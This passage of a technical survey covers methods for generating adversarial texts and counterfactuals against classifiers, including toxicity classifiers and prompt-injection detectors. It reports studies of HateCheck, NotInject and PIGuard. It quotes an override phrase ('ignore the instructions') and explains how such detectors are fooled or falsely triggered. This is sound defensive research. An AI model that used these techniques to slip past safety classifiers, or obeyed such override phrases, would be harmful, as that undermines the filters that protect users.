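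This design produces errors faster than conditioning on tokens does, but it explains less, because what the generator has learned about the classifier is spread through its parameters and can't be read as a list of words. Each new target also requires new adversarial training. When Ren and colleagues retrained the classifier on generated reviews, its accuracy on further generated reviews rose from 0 to more than 90%. But both sets came from the same generator, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise that generator's style.

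### Steering every word

Two of the people behind NaturalAdversaries, Gabriel and Palangi, had already worked on a method that consults the classifier while the text is being written. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, gave GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, five example sentences about a minority group, either all hateful or all harmless. GPT-3 then added a similar sentence. For part of the dataset they used a decoding method called ALICE, which scores each possible next word w by

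score(w) = λ₁ · log P_LM(w | text so far) + λ₂ · log P_CLF(text so far with w).

P_LM is the language model's probability for the word. P_CLF is the classifier's probability for the wrong class, so after hateful examples it is the probability that the text is harmless. Hartvigsen and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.5, so the method picks the word with the highest product of the two probabilities.

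For example, a language model might be writing a favourable review that so far reads "The plot is never". The model gives "boring" a probability of 0.25 and "dull" 0.20. The linear classifier from the earlier sections gives "The plot is never dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but "The plot is never boring" only 0.71, because it has no weight for "boring". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.18 for "boring" and 0.19 for "dull", so ALICE ranks "dull" higher, the word that NaturalAdversaries would have had to find by attribution.

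The classifier scores the whole text so far, so ALICE can exploit combinations of words that a list of separate tokens doesn't capture. However, this requires many queries for probabilities. With ten partial texts, 100 candidate words and up to 30 steps, one sentence could take as many as 30,000 scores.

Hartvigsen and colleagues compared ALICE with ordinary decoding on 125 prompts. ALICE's sentences fooled the target classifier, HateBERT, 26.4% of the time, compared with 16.8% for ordinary decoding. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 20 percentage points. They also had people label 8,960 sentences, for which the two methods used different prompts. In that sample, 59% of ALICE's toxic sentences fooled HateBERT, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. For harmless sentences, the rates were 16% and 11%.

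ALICE can fail in the same way as a VAE without discriminators, since the simplest way to make a hateful sentence look harmless to a classifier is to make it harmless. In the matched test, annotators judged only 40.3% of ALICE's sentences from hateful prompts to be toxic, compared with 67.7% of those from ordinary decoding. In the larger sample, the figures were 66.9% for ALICE and 57.9% for ordinary decoding. The different prompts may explain the reversal, but in both samples about a third or more of ALICE's sentences didn't have the label that their prompt implied.

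Hartvigsen and colleagues used those implied labels to fine-tune two classifiers, each separately on ALICE's sentences and on an equal number of ordinary sentences from the same model. The retraining test in NaturalAdversaries lacked this kind of control. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. On three human-written datasets, ALICE's sentences gave the better result in four of six comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.03. The largest difference favored the ordinary sentences, which raised HateBERT's AUC on DynaHate from 0.47 to 0.59, while ALICE's raised it to 0.54. Overall, sentences aimed at a classifier's errors were not clearly better for training than other sentences from the same model.

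### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Most later work that combines attributions with generators aims at counterfactuals, which are edits meant to change both the true label and the classifier's output. In an adversarial example, the output must differ from the true label. The linear classifier correctly labels "The plot is dull" as negative, and four edits of that sentence cover the cases where the true label, the output, both or neither change.

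| Edited sentence | True label | Classifier's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is moving | Positive | Positive | Counterfactual |
| The plot is never dull | Positive | Negative | Adversarial example |
| The plot is never moving | Negative | Positive | Adversarial example |
| The plot is so dull | Negative | Negative | Harmless rewording |

TextFooler aims for errors like "The plot is never moving", and NaturalAdversaries for errors like "The plot is never dull".

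In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) aimed to explain a classifier's decision by showing what would have changed it. MiCE first masks the 20% to 55% of a text's tokens with the largest gradients, then trains T5, a language model that fills gaps, to restore them from the remaining text and the label. To edit a new text, it masks the high-gradient tokens again but supplies a different label, so T5 fills the gaps with words that suit the new class.

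MiCE uses the classifier in this second stage. In each round, it tries four masking percentages with 15 fillings each and keeps the three most promising texts. It stops when the classifier returns the new label, or after three rounds. Each round after the first takes 180 classifier runs, and editing an average film review takes about 15 seconds.

Ross and colleagues also trained T5 on randomly masked tokens. This is close to the random-token control missing from NaturalAdversaries.

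| Dataset | Label changed, gradient masking | Label changed, random masking | Text edited, gradient masking | Text edited, random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Reading questions | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

The repeated search finds a successful edit for nearly every film review whichever tokens T5 trained on, but using gradients to choose the tokens makes the edits smaller. Labels reduce the size of the edits even more. Without labels in either stage, MiCE had to change 36.9% of a film review instead of 17.3%.

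We can't tell from these results whether attributions would help NaturalAdversaries, because MiCE uses the important tokens in the opposite way. It removes them to change the classifier's answer, while NaturalAdversaries keeps them to preserve it. For example, replacing "dull" with "moving" in "The plot is never dull" removes the word that misled the linear classifier.

MiCE can still produce an adversarial example by accident, because it checks only the classifier's label. In one review that praises a film's characters and acting, changing the final "7/10" to "4/10" was enough to make the classifier call the review negative. Ross and colleagues then counted the words in 902 small edits and found that MiCE often removed high ratings and inserted low ones to get a negative label. One odd edit thus helped reveal that the classifier relies on ratings, a problem Bastings and colleagues also mention.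 A classifier's maintainer would want NaturalAdversaries to lead to such discoveries too.

### Letting a large language model choose the words

T5 and GPT-2 needed training for each task. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) contrasts such controlled generators with general-purpose language models, which need only instructions. FIZLE, which Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues introduced in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), uses a general-purpose model. It gives the model a text and the label a DistilBERT classifier assigned to it. In the "naive" version, the model directly edits the text to change the label. In the "guided" version, it first lists the words it identifies as responsible for the label, then changes as few of them as possible.

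The model never receives DistilBERT's scores, so its list is a guess about what a classifier would use. DistilBERT only labels the finished edits. In 17 of 21 combinations of language model and dataset, the naive version changed DistilBERT's label more often than the guided version. With GPT-4o on news topics, the naive version changed the label for 90.1% of texts and the guided version for 62.5%. The guided edits stayed closer to the original, with an average similarity of 0.74 instead of 0.41. Both differences seem to arise because choosing words first limited how much the model rewrote.

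Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried something closer to an attack, asking language models for a small change that would make a text harder to classify without changing its true label. DistilBERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.3% to 80.6% on GPT-4o's versions and to 48.6% on those from Llama 2 13B. The larger drop probably doesn't mean that Llama 2, the weaker model, writes better attacks. It changed twice as much of each text as GPT-4o did, and nobody checked the labels, so many of DistilBERT's "errors" may be correct answers to pairs whose label had changed. On film reviews, GPT-4o's versions were slightly easier to classify than the originals.

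### ZeroCF and FitCF

In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's guesses with attributions from a classifier. They had found that when Llama 3 8B chose words for FIZLE on AG News (news items in four categories), it listed words absent from the text in 64.5% of cases.

The simpler method, ZeroCF, scores each word of a text by applying plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP to a BERT classifier trained on the dataset. It then prompts a language model with the text, the possible categories, BERT's label and the highest-scoring words, described as possibly important for that label. The language model's task is to change the label with minimal edits to the text. It gets no examples and no further training.

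FitCF adds examples that ZeroCF makes automatically:

1. A sentence-embedding model places the texts of the dataset in groups by similarity.
2. ZeroCF edits the texts nearest the centre of each group.
3. BERT labels each original and its edit, and FitCF discards the pairs whose labels match.
4. The remaining pairs go into a new prompt as demonstrations, along with the text to be edited and its own important words.

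Wang and colleagues used ten demonstrations for AG News and eight for the film review sentences of SST2. The FitCF prompt also specifies the edit's target category, which the ZeroCF prompt doesn't, so the two prompts differ in more than their demonstrations.

With this last pair, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | What represents the classifier | What writes the text | Classifier's part in the writing |
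|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalAdversaries | Influential tokens | Trained GPT-2 | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nothing | GAN | Labels every candidate |
| Ren and colleagues | The generator's own parameters | VAE | None after training |
| Hartvigsen and colleagues, ALICE | Nothing | GPT-3 | Scores every next word |
| Ross and colleagues, MiCE | High-gradient tokens | Trained T5 | Scores every candidate |
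| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, guided FIZLE | The language model's guesses | Prompted language model | None |
| Wang and colleagues, ZeroCF | BERT's important words | Prompted language model | None |
| Wang and colleagues, FitCF | BERT's important words | Language model with demonstrations | Checks the demonstrations |

None of these designs gives a large language model a classifier's influential words, prompts it to write a text of the opposite class that keeps them, and then tests the classifier on the result. Such a design would be the direct successor to NaturalAdversaries, and it could be built from ZeroCF by changing only the instruction and the test.

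The next table gives the share of edits that counted as changing the label. The ranges cover the four attribution methods.

| Data | Language model | FIZLE | ZeroCF | FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Llama 3 8B | 93.5% | 93.5–98.0% | 94.0–96.0% |
| AG News | Qwen2.5 32B | 49.0% | 51.0–68.0% | 56.0–62.0% |
| AG News | Qwen2.5 72B | 21.5% | 16.7–25.0% | 39.0–77.0% |
| SST2 | Llama 3 8B | 95.5% | 94.0–99.5% | 99.8–100% |
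| SST2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 86.8% | 70.5–93.0% | 89.0–90.5% |
| SST2 | Qwen2.5 72B | 92.0% | 85.0–92.0% | 95.0–96.5% |

FitCF generally did best, but not in every setting, contrary to what Wang and colleagues claim. With FIZLE, Llama 3 reached 93.5% on AG News even though most of its lists contained invented words. Evidently a language model can change a news item's category without an accurate list.

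### Who decides that the label has changed?

In these results, the language model that wrote the edit, rather than BERT, also judges whether the original and the edit belong to different categories. Wang and colleagues expect BERT to give similar results because it classifies about as well as the language models. That is reasonable for SST2, but on AG News BERT was 93% accurate and the language models were 72% to 81% accurate.

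A changed label therefore means that the language model gave its own edited text a different label. It doesn't show that the edit would change BERT's output, let alone that it exploited a weakness in BERT. At best, the language model's labels match those a human reader would give, in which case the table measures how often the true category changed.

BERT does check the demonstrations, but a change in its label doesn't show whether an edit is a counterfactual or an adversarial example. In one of the printed edits, Qwen2.5 72B replaced the name of a tennis tournament with "International Event" and changed nothing else in the match report, so the story is still about sport. FitCF would discard the pair if BERT's label stayed the same. If the label changed, BERT made a mistake, and FitCF would present the edit to the language model as a good one.

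### FitCF without the important words

To find out what the attributions contribute, Wang and colleagues ran FitCF with Qwen2.5 72B and left the important words out.

| Attribution method | AG News, with words | AG News, without | SST2, with words | SST2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 77.0% | 41.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.0% | 37.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| LIME | 45.0% | 40.7% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
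| SHAP | 39.0% | 37.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |

On AG News, the rate fell by 35.5 points for plain gradients but by only 2 to 4.5 points for the other methods. On SST2, it fell by 0 to 2.5 points. Most rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 texts per setting. With a sample that small, chance could easily produce a difference of 4.5 points on AG News.

The large drop probably reflects one unusual run more than the value of gradients. In the run that scored 77.0%, the number of word changes averaged 99% of the original length, so the model had practically rewritten the news items. The other three methods changed about a third as much. Leaving out the words reduced the edits for plain gradients to 36%, in line with the other methods. Leaving out BERT's check or halving the number of demonstrations reduced them to 34% or below.

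Demonstrations had a more consistent effect. Halving their number cut the rate on AG News to between 13.5% and 18.0% for all four attribution methods. For this model, examples of successful edits mattered more than hints about which words to change.

### Do more faithful attributions produce better edits?

Wang and colleagues also tested how well each attribution method identified the words that BERT relied on. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the drop in BERT's score when the words a method ranked highest are removed. LIME scored 0.53 to 0.68 and SHAP 0.53 to 0.62, while plain gradients scored only 0.12 to 0.21. Integrated gradients scored 0.32 to 0.50, apart from one value of −0.52 that looks like a sign error. The paper's conclusion that LIME and integrated gradients are the most faithful methods contradicts its own table.

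The ranking also differs from the one Bastings and colleagues found with planted shortcuts, where gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT. Removing words from ordinary text is a different test, and the two groups may have turned gradients into scores differently. Evidently, a method found faithful on one test won't necessarily be found faithful on another.

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between faithfulness and the quality of the edits. For one measure on AG News, ranking the methods by faithfulness and by edit quality gives the same order. But each ranking contains only four methods, and two random orderings of four items match completely one time in 24. Since the analysis covered three measures on two datasets, one perfect match is weak evidence. The method with the lowest comprehensiveness also produced the highest rate on AG News with Qwen2.5 72B, in the run that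 rewrote nearly everything.

### When the writer is also the classifier

A language model can reasonably judge its own edits when its own decisions are under study, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The model classifies a text, edits it to get the other label, and then classifies the edit. In one version, it may change only words that it has picked out as important, much as in guided FIZLE. In guided FIZLE those words are a guess about DistilBERT's decision, but here they are meant to explain the model's own decision, so the final classification tests the right system.

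*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) reverses FitCF's order, using a counterfactual to help find the important words rather than the other way round. The model first names the three most important words in a customer review. It then receives a slightly edited version of the review with a different rating, and may revise its choice. Neither method uses gradients or thousands of masked copies, but both depend on the model's account of which words it used.

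## Do classifiers built on large language models still depend on single words?

The RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers that Gabriel and colleagues attacked are encoders, which convert a text into vectors that a final layer uses to pick a label. They learned their tasks, and any shortcuts in the data, from thousands of labelled examples. A large language model can classify text without such training. Its prompt contains the text, the permitted labels and perhaps a definition, and the model answers with a label.

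A prompted model hasn't learned the shortcuts of one small dataset, but it could have learned similar ones from its general training, for instance that slurs usually come with hostility.

### Charged words in harmless text

HateCheck's harmless cases share vocabulary with its hateful ones, so they test whether a classifier depends on single words. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the share of these harmless cases that language models labelled hateful, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. The table shows the results for two of the models.

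| Harmless text containing | Llama 3 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| A hateful statement, quoted to condemn it | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| A reference to someone's hateful statement, to condemn it | 80.5% | 68.9% |
| A slur that members of the group use for themselves | 70.7% | 48.3% |
| A negated hateful statement | 37.0% | 22.0% |
| A word that is a slur only in another sense | 25.9% | 37.3% |
| A swear word | 5.7% | 26.2% |

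One charged word usually wasn't enough to make Llama 3 err. It flagged few of the harmless texts with a swear word, and only 8.0% of neutral statements that named a protected group. Reclaimed slurs were the main exception. Error rates were highest for texts that contained a whole hateful phrase the writer was condemning, a weakness that a list of separate tokens would describe poorly.

Newer models do much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four models from Chinese providers on HateCheck in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 cases that quote hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations often mentioned the quotation but still cited the words inside it as the problem.

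We can't attribute the whole improvement to better reading of context, because the two studies used different prompts. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so the newer models may have trained on its cases.

At least one of the four classifiers still mistakes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs for hate speech. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

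### Changing one word and nothing else

HateCheck also allows a cleaner test of single words, because 421 of its templates come in seven versions that differ only in the group's name. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* measures a group's excess error as

Δ(g) = average over templates of [ e(g) − average of e(h) over the other six groups h ],

where e is 1 if the classifier mislabels that group's version and 0 if it doesn't. A value of zero means that the name makes no difference on average.

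Most of GLM's false alarms about Black people disappeared under this control. Its excess error on harmless templates was 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). The results were clearer for hateful statements, where changing only the group's name was enough to change the label in 10.5% of templates with Hy4 Preview, 6.2% with DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax.

Statements about women caused most of the difference. Hy4 missed them 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Here the group's name makes a hateful text look harmless, whereas some older classifiers flag harmless posts because they name a minority.

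Some of these errors may reflect a reasonable reading. A threat to murder "that woman" could come from a private quarrel, because "woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be read as a remark about one person.

Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt didn't remove the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess error for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model wrote in some explanations that immigrants weren't on the list.

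### GPT-HateCheck

High scores on HateCheck may also be partly due to its short, simple templates. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) had GPT-3.5 write more varied cases for 24 of the 29 test types, leaving out the five about spelling. They requested 40 cases for each combination of group and test type.

A separate inference model then checked whether each case fitted its type. For a negated hateful statement, the model first had to detect a negation in the text. A program then deleted the negating words, and the model had to detect hate speech in what was left. Checks like these reduced 5,874 cases to 4,731.

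The new cases were less repetitive than HateCheck's and had a lower perplexity (21.5 compared with 67.5). In a sample of the filtered cases, crowd workers agreed with the intended label 92.7% of the time.

Jin, Wanner and Shvets tested HateBERT, an encoder, on both suites. It did worse on the generated cases for 10 of the 13 hateful test types, partly because GPT-3.5 often expressed hate without slurs or swearing. The generated cases were harder for only three of the 11 harmless types.

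The harmless cases may have been easier because the generator left out the difficult word. One case meant to contain a reclaimed slur reads "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-3.5 struggled with reclaimed slurs and with words that are slurs only in another sense.

### Trigger words and prompt-injection detectors

Some of the best evidence on false alarms comes from classifiers that protect language models. A prompt injection is a text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore its earlier ones. Developers often place a detector in front of the model to block such texts. Many of these detectors are small encoders, similar to the classifiers in NaturalAdversaries but more recent.

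In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that the detector ProtectAIv2 flagged a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, and that most of the detector's attention went to the word "ignore". They built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless texts, to measure how common such errors are.

They first ranked all the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts by frequency, then calculated

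Δr(w) = rank of w in the harmless texts − rank of w in the attacks.

A word that ranks 3,000th in harmless texts and 50th in attacks scores 2,950, which makes it a likely trigger word. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless texts with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results.

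The table shows the share of harmless texts that each system flagged and the share of real attacks it caught. Li and Liu trained the InjecGuard detector themselves.

| System | One trigger word | Two | Three | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
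| LlamaGuard3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 8.9% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged most ordinary text too, so its result is weak evidence about trigger words. ProtectAIv2's result is clearer, since its false alarms more than doubled when the text contained three trigger words instead of one. LlamaGuard3, a language model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, raised almost no false alarms but also missed most attacks.

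GPT-4o is the most relevant classifier here because it is a large language model that caught most attacks. It flagged 5 of the 113 texts with one trigger word and 24 of those with three, a difference of 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 25). The number of trigger words may not be the only cause, because the two groups also contain different kinds of text. More than half of the texts with one trigger word are everyday queries, compared with a sixth of those with three, which include many more technical questions.

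Newer guardrails built on language models seem less sensitive to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that false alarms on NotInject rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three for Granite, and from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma had none. These systems detect unsafe content in general, so a low rate could also mean they don't treat phrases like "ignore the instructions" as a sign of danger.

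### Finding a detector's biased tokens and retraining it

For training, Li and Liu used a different way of finding words, which starts from the detector itself. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flags must be biased:

biased tokens = { t in the vocabulary : f(t) = attack }.

This method needs only the detector's labels. One pass through the vocabulary covers the whole detector, whereas LIME has to be run again for every text.

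The test has limits, though. A detector may flag "ignore" on its own but correctly classify sentences that contain it, and the test misses phrases whose separate words look harmless. The test would also work less well for hate speech, where a slur on its own can reasonably count as hateful.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences around random combinations of one, two or three biased tokens. After another check for attacks, the researchers added the remaining sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The table shows the detector's accuracy for different numbers of generated sentences.

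| Generated sentences | Harmless text with trigger words | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 86.0% | 71.1% |

With 1,000 sentences, false alarms on NotInject fell by almost two thirds and the detector caught slightly more attacks. With 2,000, it caught fewer attacks than before. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same test sets, so the reported result is probably a little optimistic.

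Training the detector from scratch with the generated sentences worked much better than fine-tuning the existing detector with them, which raised accuracy on NotInject only to 68.1%. Li and Liu also tried a method by Wang, Sridhar and colleagues that reduces a classifier's reliance on shortcut words. It raised accuracy on NotInject to 86.7%, nearly as high as training from scratch with the generated sentences, but lowered the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

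The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the detector and reports a 30.4% lead over the best earlier model, compared with 30.8% in the first version. The 30.8% is a relative gain. In that version, the detector's average accuracy over the three kinds of text was 83.5%, about 20 points above ProtectAIv2's 63.8%.

GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training sentences and the NotInject test, with the same kind of prompt. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise that model's harmless sentences as well as to rely less on trigger words. Training on 1,000 GPT-4o-mini sentences that contain no biased tokens would separate the two effects, but Li and Liu don't report this test.

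Later work supports this concern. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained detectors on harmless texts that resemble attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on test texts they had built in a similar way, but remained common on security-related texts from public collections. A larger training set of this kind didn't solve the problem.

Even at its most favourable threshold, their fine-tuned DeBERTa flagged 22.6% of the harmless public texts. A linear classifier based on word frequencies flagged 24.1%, so DeBERTa's ability to use context seems to have helped very little on these texts.

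PIGuard has a similar problem with text from software tools. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on harmless outputs from AI agents' tools, such as a message confirming a new password. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them in one benchmark, enough to stop 59.8% of the agents' tasks. ProtectAIv2 flagged 30.1%, but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. These errors may come from the unfamiliar format as much as from particular words. Other detectors flagged less than 1% of the same outputs.

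### Measuring word importance from a language model's answers

Finding influential tokens is harder when the classifier is a commercial language model. Users don't have its parameters, so they can't compute integrated gradients, and they pay for every query. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* estimates that LIME and SHAP need 100 to 1,000 calls to explain one classification.

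Some providers return the probabilities of the words in an answer, which makes SHAP possible. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, prompted OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini to classify news items by answering with a single digit. They removed or altered tokens in the news item, left the instructions alone, and recorded how the probability of each digit changed. To move texts from class A to class B, they ranked words by

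ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w),

where S is a word's average SHAP score for a class over a small set of texts. A high value marks a word that supports A but not B.

They then replaced high-ranking words with synonyms. When any wrong class counted as success, this changed the predicted label of 7.7% of correctly classified English news items for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for OpenChat and 2.3% for a fine-tuned BERT. On Polish Wikipedia articles, the rates were 0.3%, 0% and 1.7%, respectively.

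The English results don't necessarily mean that language models depend more on single words than BERT does. BERT was trained on this news collection and was 95% accurate, while the language models had only a description of the categories and were 85% accurate, so more of the items may have been borderline for them. In one example, replacing "state" with "commonwealth" moved a story about paying $14 billion to New York's schools from world news to business, though a reader could defend either category.

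If the provider returns only the label, LIME and SHAP may find no important words. The simplest alternative is to ask the model which words mattered, but its answer may not describe how it reached the decision. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* compares asking directly with two other methods. In the one already described, the model revises its choice of words after receiving a counterfactual. In the other, it chooses only after comparing the original text with the counterfactual.

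To score the chosen words, the researchers hide them and have the model fill the gaps so that the review's sentiment changes. The model then classifies the new review, and the decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label changes. Changing the sentiment of "The plot is dull" is easy when "dull" is hidden and much harder when "plot" is.

With GPT-4o and film review sentences averaging 18 words, replacing one word changed the label 62% of the time with the direct question and 65% and 69% of the time with the two counterfactual methods. Across all datasets and models, the counterfactual methods ranged from 8 points worse to 8 points better than the direct question. Each dataset had only 100 reviews, so the evidence that counterfactuals help is weak.

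A high rate also doesn't show that a model relies too much on a word, because the replacement is meant to change the true label along with the model's answer.

None of the studies described here ran both stages of NaturalAdversaries against a current large language model. Gniewkowski and colleagues measured word importance in language models but only edited existing texts. Li and Liu generated new texts around a classifier's biased tokens, but the classifier was a DeBERTa model, and they don't report how many of the new texts it flagged before retraining. The results on HateCheck and NotInject show that single words can still affect language models' decisions, but the words in both suites were chosen by people or based on word counts. It is unknown whether using a model's own influential tokens would lead to more errors.
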